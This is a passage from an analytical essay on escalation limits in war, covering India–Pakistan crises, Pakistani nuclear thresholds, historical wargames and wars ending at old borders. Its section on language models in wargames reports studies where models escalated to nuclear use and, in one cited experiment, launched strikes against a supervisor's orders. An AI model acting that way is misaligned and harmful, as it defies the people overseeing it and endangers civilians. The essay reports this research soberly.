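| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam | Fired missiles and drones, eventually at air bases | Short of a ground invasion |

The Line of Control is the military boundary that divides Kashmir, which both countries claim in full. The two governments fixed its course in 1972. South of Kashmir they share an ordinary international border.

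### Kargil and the return to the line

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani infantry crossed the Line of Control near the town of Kargil and dug in on the heights. Pakistan claimed the men were Kashmiri militants. By 7 May Indian commanders had asked for air strikes, but *The 1962 India-China War and Kargil 1999* (Sukumaran 2003) records that the cabinet agreed only on 25 May, on condition that the aircraft stayed on India's side of the line. This restriction made it harder to attack ridges close to the line. India lost two fighters and a helicopter in the first three days of air operations but kept the restriction. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World*, the war lasted 74 days and left more than 1,000 killed and wounded on each side.

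On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Clinton in Washington and agreed to restore the Line of Control. By the end of the month the fighting was over and the line was back in force.

Kargil fits Schelling's theory well. The Line of Control was on both countries' maps, and India stayed on its side despite the disadvantage, even though Pakistan had crossed first. In Korea, by contrast, Washington had thought that the 38th parallel no longer counted as a boundary once North Korea invaded. But India also had another reason for restraint, since staying on its side made it easier to win American support. Pakistan's claim that the fighters were militants also made it easier to retreat, because the government never had to admit that it was withdrawing an army.

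### From mobilisation to Balakot

After the attack on its parliament in December 2001, India moved several hundred thousand troops towards Pakistan, and Pakistan mobilised too. The armies faced each other for about ten months. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, noted that nuclear threats featured prominently. But neither army invaded, and India's forces had moved too slowly to achieve surprise.

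The Indian army's remedy was Cold Start, which the Carnegie Endowment (2016) describes as a plan for up to eight armoured brigades to drive as far as 50 km into Pakistan without crossing its nuclear thresholds. Pakistan developed a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, partly to counter such an attack. India has never carried out the plan.

India first openly sent soldiers across the Line of Control in September 2016, after the attack at Uri. Special forces raided what India called launch pads for militants and returned the same night. India announced the raid and said that it planned no more. Pakistan denied the raid, acknowledging only that Indian troops had fired across the line, so it had no raid to retaliate for. Both sides had kept quiet about the breach in the secret air war over Korea, but in this case one side's denial was enough to avoid escalation.

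In February 2019, after the bombing at Pulwama, Indian aircraft crossed the Line of Control and bombed a site near Balakot, in a Pakistani province outside Kashmir. India said it had hit a militant camp and called the strike "non-military." The next day Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs near Indian army positions in Kashmir, and Pakistan said they had missed on purpose. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, whom it released two days later. India claimed to have shot down a Pakistani F-16, but Pakistan denied losing one.

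Both governments could present the result as a success and stop, although they hadn't followed quite the same rule. India had gone beyond Kashmir but avoided the Pakistani army, while Pakistan had stayed within Kashmir but bombed near Indian soldiers.

### May 2025: the first strikes

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and the next day suspended its part in the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers both countries depend on. Pakistan replied that it would treat any attempt to divert the water as an act of war.

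The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the fighting that followed. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites, five in Pakistani-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Two of the Punjab sites, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deeper in the province than any target India had attacked since the 1971 war. India did not strike Pakistani military targets. It said it had hit only "terrorist infrastructure" and described the strikes as "focused, measured, and non-escalatory."

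This limit was distinct, and India had announced it, but observing it may have made India's losses worse. India did not attack Pakistan's air defences first, and Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Clary thought the fighting could have ended that day, since India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had shown it could inflict losses in return. But Pakistan's leaders apparently thought they had not done enough to deter another attack.

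### Drones, air bases and a nuclear signal

That night, according to India, Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles. On the morning of 8 May, India sent drones against air-defence radars and said that it had acted "in the same domain, with the same intensity as Pakistan." Like Iran's 14 missiles at Al Udeid, the reply was meant to be recognised as a matching one. But Pakistan publicly denied having sent any drones, so its people saw a new Indian attack instead of a reply. India also hit targets in Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities, after attacks on much smaller Indian cities. Denial had helped to end the exchange in 2016, but in 2025 it made it harder to recognise that India was trying to match Pakistan's attack.

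On the night of 9–10 May India struck at least 11 military sites, including several air bases. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and said it had targeted 15 Indian bases. India's targets included Nur Khan, an air base beside Pakistan's army headquarters at Rawalpindi. According to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, the base is just over a mile from the body that plans for nuclear war. Clary warned in the same report that Pakistan may have seen more danger in the strike than India intended.

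The next morning Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. This was the most open nuclear signal of the crisis, but Washington was already alarmed. Vice President JD Vance had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi on 9 May, before the strikes on the air bases, after receiving worrying intelligence that American officials did not describe.

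There were also rumours that India had struck Kirana Hills, which many people believe to be a nuclear storage site. India denied it, and Clary found very little evidence for it. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said in August 2026 that India had not deliberately attacked the site, but that a drone searching for radars nearby might have come down there. India and Pakistan have had an agreement since 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them each January, but the agreement doesn't prevent that kind of accident.

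### What the two sides still dispute

The ceasefire came on the afternoon of 10 May. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had spoken to Pakistan's army chief and India's foreign minister. The two countries' directors of military operations then agreed over their hotline to stop fighting. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did and said the United States had mediated it.

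| Question | India's account | Pakistan's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who died in the first strikes? | More than 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Pakistan had time to empty the sites, so a large militant toll is unlikely |
| How many Indian aircraft were lost? | Some, with no number given | Six | Signs of up to four |
| Were Pakistani aircraft shot down? | Five fighters and one larger aircraft | None | No public proof |
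| What damage did Indian bases suffer? | Limited, at four sites | Major | Satellite images show little |
| Who arranged the ceasefire? | The two militaries, directly | The United States helped | American officials carried messages, and the final agreement was made over the hotline |

Clary concluded that the United States played a major role, though he described it as an "imperfect telephone." Trump also said that he had used trade as an inducement, which India denies. India has reason to reject talk of mediation because it has long insisted on dealing with Pakistan directly over Kashmir, while Pakistan wants other countries involved.

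The Week also reports Chauhan's statement that India's strategy required it to strike last. If both governments had insisted on this, the exchange could not have ended. But their attacks overlapped on the final night, and Clary doubted that either could have been sure "whose turn it was." The confusion may have helped them stop, because each could claim to have struck last.

Other limits held throughout. Neither side sent piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and their navies did not fight. In Kashmir, where firing across the line killed more than 50 people, neither army tried to seize and keep the other's posts. Ground forces did not exchange fire along the international border further south. The actions both sides avoided differed in kind from those they took, but that difference may not explain all of the restraint. Clary attributed the absence of piloted aircraft to fear of air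 defences. India could also reach its targets with missiles fired from its own side, so sending aircraft across would have added danger for little gain.

### Since the ceasefire

Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said that India would answer future terrorist attacks on its own terms and would not give in to nuclear blackmail. In November 2025 a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than ten people. India called it terrorism but did not attack Pakistan.

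The two countries had not resumed missile or air strikes by early December 2026, but incidents continued along the Line of Control. Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir* reported that in July 2026 Indian soldiers fired at suspicious movement in Rajouri district and drew small-arms fire from the other side. By Kakkar's count in *India*, Indian forces stopped at least ten attempts by militants to cross the line between January and 18 October. Soldiers fired at suspicious movement again on 16 November, this time in Poonch, according to IANS's *Army opens fire after suspicious movement along LoC in J&K's Poonch* (2026).

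A shooting on 2 October, in which Indian guards killed two Pakistanis, was more unusual because it happened on the international border in Punjab, which had stayed largely peaceful. Pakistani officials told state television that the men were unarmed civilians who had walked a few steps past a border pillar, while Indian media said guards suspected them of trying to enter India. AP's *Indian border guards kill 2 on border with Pakistan, raising tensions* gives both versions.

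Both governments also still describe May 2025 as proof that their approach worked. In October, after remarks by India's defence minister, Pakistan told India to learn from May 2025 and promised a "forceful response" to any attack, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression* (2026). In November, India's new defence chief, General N. S. Raja Subramani, called the timing of India's exit an excellent example of controlling escalation, according to Amar Ujala's *चीन की मदद से बढ़ रही पाकिस्तान की ताकत* (2026).

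### Pakistan's four nuclear conditions

Pakistan has never published a full nuclear doctrine. The best-known account of its thresholds comes from General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the military body in charge of its nuclear weapons. He described them to two Italian physicists, Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002), in *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan*. Pakistan would use the weapons only if its existence as a state was at stake, which could happen in four ways:

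- India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
- India destroys a large part of its land or air forces.
- India strangles its economy, for example with a naval blockade or by stopping the waters of the Indus.
- India destabilises it politically or causes large-scale internal subversion.

An Indian commander could not tell from any of these conditions where to stop. "A large part" of an air force could mean three bases or ten. The condition about subversion is even vaguer, because Pakistan already accuses India of sponsoring militant groups on its territory. When the physicists suggested that the conditions were too broad and vague, Kidwai replied that there was no danger if both sides made rational decisions. The physicists found this "far from reassuring" and compared the policy to a local doomsday machine.

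Pakistan has reasons to leave the conditions vague. Its conventional forces are weaker than India's, and India would know from a precise threshold how much it could safely do. The Arms Control Association, an American group, has also published the argument that ambiguity has let Pakistan adjust its policy as India's forces and plans have changed.

An invented example shows how a vague nuclear threshold might deter an attack. Suppose India values each kilometre it advances at 1 and a nuclear war at −1,000. If Pakistan credibly announces a threshold at 50 km, India can advance 49 km and gain 49. If India instead thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 km, an advance of 10 km carries a 10% chance of nuclear war. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −91, so India does better not to advance.

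But the vague threshold deters small attacks only if India believes that it might be very low. If Indian planners are sure that it lies between 50 and 100 km, they can still advance 50 km without risk of crossing it. Cold Start relied on such a belief. Pakistan built the Nasr to try to make early nuclear use more believable. In 2002, Kidwai had told the physicists that nuclear artillery was not then part of Pakistan's programme. The physicists had predicted that a more varied arsenal would make Pakistan's threats more credible and nuclear use in a crisis more likely.

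In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling also defended threats that leave something to chance, and compared the brink of war to a slope on which both sides might slip, rather than the edge of a cliff. A vague threshold can discourage an enemy from starting to advance, while a clear one helps enemies already fighting find the same place to stop. Pakistan keeps its threshold vague to deter an advance, which makes a shared stopping place somewhat harder to find.

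India has not invaded Pakistan or blockaded its ports since 1999, as we would expect if Pakistan's vagueness about its nuclear threshold deterred India. A clear threshold, foreign pressure or the likely losses in a large war could also explain this restraint. Vagueness did not prevent India's smaller attacks in 2016, 2019 and 2025, and it's doubtful any nuclear threat could have, since Pakistan would be unlikely to risk its own destruction over a raid.

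### New limits or fewer limits?

One reading of these crises is that whenever a limit was broken, another that both sides could recognise replaced it. Once India had crossed the Line of Control, it stayed within Kashmir. When it went beyond Kashmir, it struck only militant sites, and when it attacked air bases, it did not send in its army. Each limit marked off a different kind of action, and every crisis ended well short of full war. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from the British think tank BASIC, attributes this restraint to "mutual confidence" that neither side will force the other into humiliating defeat or nuclear use. That confidence could explain why both sides wanted to stop, but it would not explain their choice of limits.

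On a more pessimistic reading, each crossing set a precedent, and fewer limits now remain. Comparing the death toll of each attack with India's response gives this some support. The Mumbai attack killed by far the most people but brought no military response, while the Pahalgam attack killed fewer people than the Pulwama attack but brought a much larger response. Between 2008 and May 2025, India's responses grew over time regardless of the death toll. The limit of striking only militant targets held in 2016 and 2019 but lasted little more than a day in 2025.

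Factors other than precedent could also explain this growth. India had a different government in 2008, and by 2025 both countries had weapons that they lacked in 2019. Some of the movement has also been toward restraint. Indian pilots crossed the Line of Control in 2019 but not in 2025, and India did not retaliate after the Delhi bombing. Still, the pessimistic reading is consistent with Schelling's theory, because he thought that breaking one rule weakened the others.

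India's opening move in the next crisis would help show which reading is right. If India responded to a similar attack by again striking only militant sites, that would show that a limit can hold again after being broken. If it began by striking air bases, that would suggest that it now starts where it ended in 2025. India might also hold back because Pakistan's air defences had improved, so a single case could mislead. Records of the cabinet's discussions would be better evidence if they showed whether ministers looked for a limit that Pakistan would recognise or just wanted a stronger response than last time.

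Researchers could also adapt Schelling's prize test without waiting for a crisis. They could ask retired officers in both countries to write down separately where the next exchange of strikes would stop, and reward them only for matching someone from the other side. If most wrote "no ground invasion," the two countries would probably still share at least one limit. If most Indian officers named one limit and most Pakistani officers another, each country might expect the other to stop at a limit the other had never considered.

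## How do players treat thresholds in wargames?

Schelling's prize test would ask officers to name a limit, while a wargame has them decide whether to cross one. Players act as the leaders of opposing sides in an invented crisis. They decide what to do, a control team of umpires works out the consequences, and the players decide again. Researchers can listen to the players' discussions, whereas governments seldom publish what their leaders said to each other before crossing a threshold or stopping at it.

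Most wargames are run only once. An experimental wargame repeats the same crisis many times with different players and changes one feature, such as the weapons available, so that researchers can compare the groups. Repetition helps to show whether an outcome was a fluke, but it can't make the stakes real, and it often means recruiting players who would never advise a president. In both kinds of game, the designers write the scenario and often the options too, so players may cross a threshold because the rules reward it or stop at one because they have no other option.

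### The war that would not start

In the autumn of 1961, American officials played through the Berlin crisis while it was happening, in games that Schelling helped to run. The Hoover Institution's archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* covers a four-move game held from 8 to 11 September, with two teams of about four people drawn from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House. Another session followed at Camp David three weeks later. According to Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, Schelling could not get the players to start a nuclear war, however hard the control team provoked them.

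A participant in the American crisis games of the early 1960s described them to the Boston broadcaster WGBH. The first game was meant to study events at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, because the organisers expected the war to turn nuclear almost at once. Over many games, hardly anything happened there. The control team fed both sides false information about each other to make them more aggressive, but this rarely worked.

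The players treated nuclear weapons as different in kind, but they usually stopped well before using them, at the point where Soviet and American soldiers would shoot at each other. They took it for granted that this must not happen. The team playing the Soviet Union was much more willing to confront the Americans with East German troops than with its own. Each side tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other, for example by sending a convoy down the road to Berlin with orders to fire only if fired upon. Speed mattered more than size, because a platoon that arrived within a day could achieve as much as a company that arrived after three days.

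Another game tested a plan in which the Americans, British, French and Germans had agreed in advance what they would do at each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, the players concluded that the plan had mainly shifted their argument from what to do next to which stage they were in. Israel and Hezbollah had the same trouble with their 1993 understanding.

The participant thought the games suggested that "real escalation is hard to get going," but was more confident of the narrower conclusion that officials of the time could not bring themselves to be reckless even in a game. These officials also expected the Soviets to be as cautious as they were, which makes the games poor evidence that enemies see the same threshold. Americans and their allies played both sides, so the two teams agreed about the rules partly because they came from the same offices.

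### Archived games and Proud Prophet

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) looked for the same reluctance in the declassified records of 26 games that American officials played between 1958 and 1972. He found that players held back from nuclear attack partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Any of these reasons could restrain one side regardless of the limit the other had in mind, so the findings support Schelling's belief that players are cautious more than his explanation of where limits fall.

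The players may also have been an unusual generation. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) points out that many of the people at RAND, where political-military gaming developed in the 1950s, had fled or lived through the Second World War.

Proud Prophet, a wargame held in 1983, had the opposite result, which Frank Jones describes in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room. Schelling suggested the game to Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and then directed the control team. It involved several hundred people and ran for 12 days spread over seven weeks. Weinberger and the country's top general secretly made the American decisions through stand-ins.

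The war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn. Soviet forces invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases, and when they started to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear shells. The Soviet team responded with a similar strike. Both sides then used larger weapons against ports and bridges, followed by strategic weapons against military targets. Finally Weinberger ordered a general nuclear attack, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

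Each of these steps crossed a distinct line, but one limit lasted into the strategic exchange. Jones writes that the continental United States and the European Soviet Union stayed untouched until the end, though he also lists strikes on Baltiysk and near Kaliningrad, which were Soviet territory. The teams used a hotline to explain what they were doing, but neither believed the other. The official report on the game concluded that what one side considers "simple and clear signals are hard for the other side to understand."

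The most likely reason these players did what those of 1961 would not is that they were testing existing war plans. NATO's doctrine had three stages, ending in a general nuclear response, and the American team went through them in order. The Soviet team followed Soviet plans as American experts understood them. So the game may show where the plans led without showing what leaders would do if they felt free to ignore them. Weinberger reportedly dropped several of the strategies afterwards, including early nuclear use.

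The record is too thin to settle this. The Pentagon has released the report only with heavy redactions. Jones relies mostly on Paul Bracken's account of the game, a journalist's article, and an interview given 39 years after the game by Phillip Karber, who helped create it and stood in for Weinberger. These accounts preserve the order of events better than the reasoning at each step. According to the Hoover Institution, the design also included selected issues that interested Weinberger.

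### Changing one thing at a time

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer report on a crisis game they ran with 580 players to find out how cyber weapons affect nuclear stability. Teams acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing a rival of similar strength. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability, some learned that they could exploit one in their rival's system, some learned both, and some learned neither.

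Fear of being hacked did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first. More worryingly, confidence in a cyber exploit encouraged the teams that had one to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Teams that knew they were vulnerable to hacking were inclined to let subordinates or machines launch the weapons, which raises the risk of an accident.

These players appear to have kept the firebreak but not counted a cyber attack on nuclear command as crossing it. The enemy might disagree, since a government that loses contact with its missiles may care little whether a bomb or a cyber attack was the cause. The game couldn't show whether both sides would see the same threshold, because the teams responded to a scripted opponent.

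In *Evidence of the Unthinkable* (2023), Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum use an online game called SIGNAL to study low-yield nuclear weapons. Three players control rival countries, and the researchers vary whether the arsenals include low-yield weapons. Players who have one may use it instead of a larger nuclear weapon or instead of a conventional one, and only the second substitution weakens the firebreak. Comparing games with and without low-yield weapons can separate these two effects, which a single game like Proud Prophet can't do. An online game can also reach far more people than one held at the Pentagon, but most of them have never had to think about a nuclear strike on a real city.

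In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals faced the same crisis, except that the enemy had shot down a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. Players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint. A survey experiment and short case studies supported the result. President Trump showed similar restraint in June 2019, when he called off a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. He said that a pilot on board would have made a big difference.

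Crewed and uncrewed aircraft differ in kind, and the players responded to the difference. But they were deciding how to respond to losing their own aircraft. The side that fires the missile may also consider drones acceptable targets, or it may not care about the difference, and it may not know whether anyone was on board. The players also didn't need a convention to judge that losing a pilot was worse, because a death is a real harm.

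### The first games between language models

Researchers have also put language models in the players' seats. They can repeat a crisis thousands of times and read a written rationale for every move, although a model may not have decided for the reasons it gives. (Their record in pure coordination games is mixed.)

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each play all eight countries in a simulated world. Every day for two weeks, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers escalated the most.

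In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on much of the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with the details of the scenario. The game offered no nuclear options, so it provides no evidence about the firebreak.

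*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 experiment found catastrophic choices in 12 newer models, which sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. More reasoning did not prevent this. But in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed that the instructions made a large difference. They reran part of Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they told it to write down ideas for de-escalation before choosing, its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions fell from about six per ten games to zero. Making the model's choice of words less random also cut the score by nearly half.

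### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against each other and against copies of themselves. The models led two invented states whose strengths and leaders roughly matched those of the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw each option described in words, without a number showing its rank.

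| Model | Reached the level of nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95% of Payne's 21 games. This may overstate how often a model fired a nuclear weapon, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike. If he counted the highest level reached, a model that only threatened cities would also be counted as reaching nuclear use.

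The models recognised the firebreak, since all of them described nuclear use as a different kind of step, but they crossed it anyway. They treated all-out war, a much higher threshold, as the line that mattered. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that randomly made some moves more violent. In one of those games, it had ordered several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets," and the rule turned them into an attack on cities.

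This looks like one of the fallback limits that Schelling hoped might survive a first use, but it is doubtful that the two sides shared it. Models de-escalated a quarter of the time after an opponent's nuclear action, and only 18% of the time after a move at the level of nuclear use. GPT-5.2 showed the clearest mutual restraint when it played itself in a crisis about alliances. In 40 turns, neither copy went further than warning that it might consider nuclear weapons, even as one slowly lost ground. Two copies of one model have expectations about as similar as two players' can be, yet two copies of Claude, in a different crisis, escalated to the nuclear level by the fourth turn and ended the game by the seventh.

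Payne's rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after either side had used a nuclear weapon, which made the first use more valuable. Because a concession could only widen the gap between the sides' actions, it is less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, although Payne found this puzzling.

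The prompts also encouraged nuclear use. In one, both sides read that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another acknowledged the nuclear taboo but added that, with the regime facing destruction, "all options must be considered." GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. The games with deadlines also had more frightening stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

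### One model, several menus

Two other studies in 2026 also tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a real nuclear-armed state in 76 crises. A model could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using it, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. There was no opponent and no score. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. These models rarely recommended crossing the threshold of nuclear use, which Payne's models crossed, but they treated nuclear threats as a fairly ordinary option.

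In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested a language model in a scenario with no practical reason for restraint. The model advised a country in the last round of a board game. The country had already armed its nuclear weapons, and its enemy had none. Launching guaranteed victory, and the country's leadership expected to win. Fear of retaliation could not explain a refusal to recommend a launch, so there had to be another reason, such as treating nuclear weapons as different in kind from conventional ones.

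| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a state, with five options and no winner | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 1 game in 6 |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state that must be ahead when time runs out | 8 games in 8 |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against an enemy that can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

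The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to cross the threshold and a single question offers only one. But the range is too wide for that difference alone to explain, so any description of GPT-5.2 as restrained or reckless has to specify what it was asked.

Some models did hold back in Touchent's game. When their side was already certain to win without a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs and Gemini Pro 3.1 in 53%. When the same prompt was in Japanese, these rates fell to 0% and 13%. Sonnet launched less often when it used moral language. Of its 30 English answers, 13 used words such as "civilians" or "genocide," which were not in the prompt. Only one of those 13 chose to launch, compared with 11 of the other 17. Telling Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%.

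In the benchmark, the choice of country affected the answers more than adding sentences about a threat to its survival. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 31% of the answers when the state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. To check whether the listed options left something out, they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, mostly to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

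A threshold that moves with the language of the prompt is weak, and an enemy could hardly expect a model to observe it. This finding is about these models, most of which already have successors, and it applies poorly to governments. A president lives in the country the enemy would hit, and has advisers, allies and an army that may object. The models also learned from human writing, including decades of argument about nuclear strategy. When a model mentions escalation ladders or the value of seeming irrational, as several of Payne's did, it may be repeating Herman Kahn and Schelling, so it can't count as independent support for either.

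These studies also do not show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and nobody has had officials play Payne's 21 games under the same rules. The officials who played in 1961 were unwilling to start a nuclear war, but their game did not award territory for starting one.

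## Why do wars often stop at old lines?

Governments at war have to find a stopping place themselves, and they often choose a line that is older than the war, as India and Pakistan did after Kargil. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling noted "a strong attraction to the status quo ante," meaning the situation, especially the borders, before the war. He accepted that armies find rivers and old boundaries convenient, but he thought these lines often mattered more for their power to "crystallize agreement."

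A government that gives up land wants to know that the enemy won't then ask for more. Suppose it is thinking of withdrawing from land it values at 20, and that fighting on would cost it 30. If it withdraws to the old border, it sees a 10% chance that the enemy will press on and take land worth another 40. Its expected loss is 20 + 0.1 × 40, or 24, so it should withdraw. If it gives up the same amount of land but stops at a line that nothing marks, it might put the chance of further demands at 60%. The expected loss is then 20 + 0.6 × 40, or 44, and it should fight on. (These figures are invented.)

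A former administrative boundary can also serve as a focal point. When the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, the boundaries between their republics became international borders, although nobody had drawn them for that purpose. African governments agreed in 1964 to keep the borders they had inherited from colonial rule. About 44% of those borders are straight lines, as Jeffrey Herbst noted in *The Creation and Maintenance of National Boundaries in Africa* (1989), so few people could have thought them natural or fair.

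### Other reasons for stopping at an old line

An army may stop because going further would bring too many losses, in which case the line reflects the balance of forces. It may stop at a ridge or river because the ground is easy to defend. Or a government may return to the old border because other states refuse to recognise conquests, which the United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits.

These explanations are hard to separate because old borders often follow rivers and mountains, and the norm against conquest protects whatever border existed before the war. The most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different lines. The balance of forces can't be the whole reason an army leaves land it could easily have held. If a war ends at the front even though a famous old border lies close by, the attraction of the old border was evidently not enough.

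### The Korean armistice

Korea is a case of the second kind. By the spring of 1951 the armies had crossed the 38th parallel at least four times, and the front had settled near it. Officials on both sides publicly mentioned the parallel before talks began. Early in June the UN secretary-general, Trygve Lie, said that a ceasefire roughly along it would achieve the UN's main purpose, and the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators much the same. On 23 June the Soviet delegate to the UN, Jacob Malik, suggested that both sides withdraw from the parallel.

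When talks opened in July, the Chinese and North Korean delegates proposed the parallel, with each army pulling back ten kilometres. The chief UN negotiator, Admiral Turner Joy, refused. Most of the front lay north of the parallel, on hills that were easier to defend. He first asked for a line well north of the front, arguing that the communist side should give up territory in return for an end to the UN's air and naval attacks. By the autumn the UN side had dropped this demand and was insisting on the line of contact, where the armies stood.

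The communist side gave way, and on 27 November 1951 the negotiators agreed to use the line of contact as the armistice line, provided that they signed an armistice within 30 days. They missed the deadline because they could not agree about prisoners of war, and the fighting went on for another twenty months. When they signed on 27 July 1953, they still used the line of contact, which had moved since 1951. The armistice line crosses the parallel at an angle, leaving the city of Kaesong to the North and a larger area in the east to the South.

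If someone had used Schelling's theory in June 1951 to predict the Korean armistice line, they would probably have chosen the 38th parallel. The armistice set a different line, but Schelling still described the parallel afterward as "a powerful focus for a stalemate."

Schelling's defenders can reply that the line of contact was also a focal point, because it was the only line that required neither army to give up ground it held. Joy's first proposal, a line thirty kilometres north of the front, was no more obvious than one at twenty, and negotiators dropped it first. But this defence is too easy, because every war has a front, and the balance of forces explains why a war ends there at least as well as a focal point does.

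One way to avoid reasoning backwards is to look at which lines people named before the result was known, and this favours the 38th parallel. Another is to look at places where there was no front to follow, such as the islands off the North Korean coast. UN forces controlled the sea and held many of these islands. The *Korean Armistice Agreement* (1953) required each side to leave coastal islands that the other had controlled on 24 June 1950, the day before the invasion. Off the west coast it used an old provincial boundary, except for five named groups of islands that stayed with the UN side. The balance of forces would have left the UN holding all of them. This is modest evidence, because the UN may not have valued the islands highly, but it suggests that negotiators turned to old lines when they had no front to follow.

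The Korean case also shows a disadvantage of stopping at the front. Because the line would be wherever the armies stood on the day of signing, each side had a reason to seize more ground before then. Chinese forces attacked around Kumsong two weeks before the armistice and pushed the line south. If the negotiators had chosen the 38th parallel, capturing a hill in July 1953 would have mattered much less.

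### Iran, Iraq and Kuwait

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. By June 1982 Iran had recovered most of the land it had lost, and Iraq announced that it would withdraw to the border. Iran crossed the border the next month and fought for six more years, hoping to bring down Saddam Hussein. It accepted a UN ceasefire in July 1988 after a series of defeats. Iraq kept some Iranian land until August 1990, when it needed peace with Iran after invading Kuwait.

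The war therefore ended close to where it began, but the old border had been available as a stopping place since 1982. Both governments knew where it was, and Iraq had offered to withdraw to it. A focal point could not end the war while Iran still preferred to keep fighting, but once both governments wanted to stop, they could use the border as a stopping place.

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, occupied part of southern Iraq, and then left. The coalition could have held that land, so neither the balance of forces nor the terrain explains why it went back to the border. But it had gone to war, with the UN's approval, to restore Kuwait. The norm against conquest and the attraction of the old border both lead us to expect this result, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

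### What the statistics add

In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), Mark Zacher counted how often territorial wars ended with some land changing hands. About 80% of the wars in his count did between 1648 and 1945, compared with 12 of 40, or 30%, between 1946 and 2000. He attributed the fall mainly to a norm against changing borders by force.

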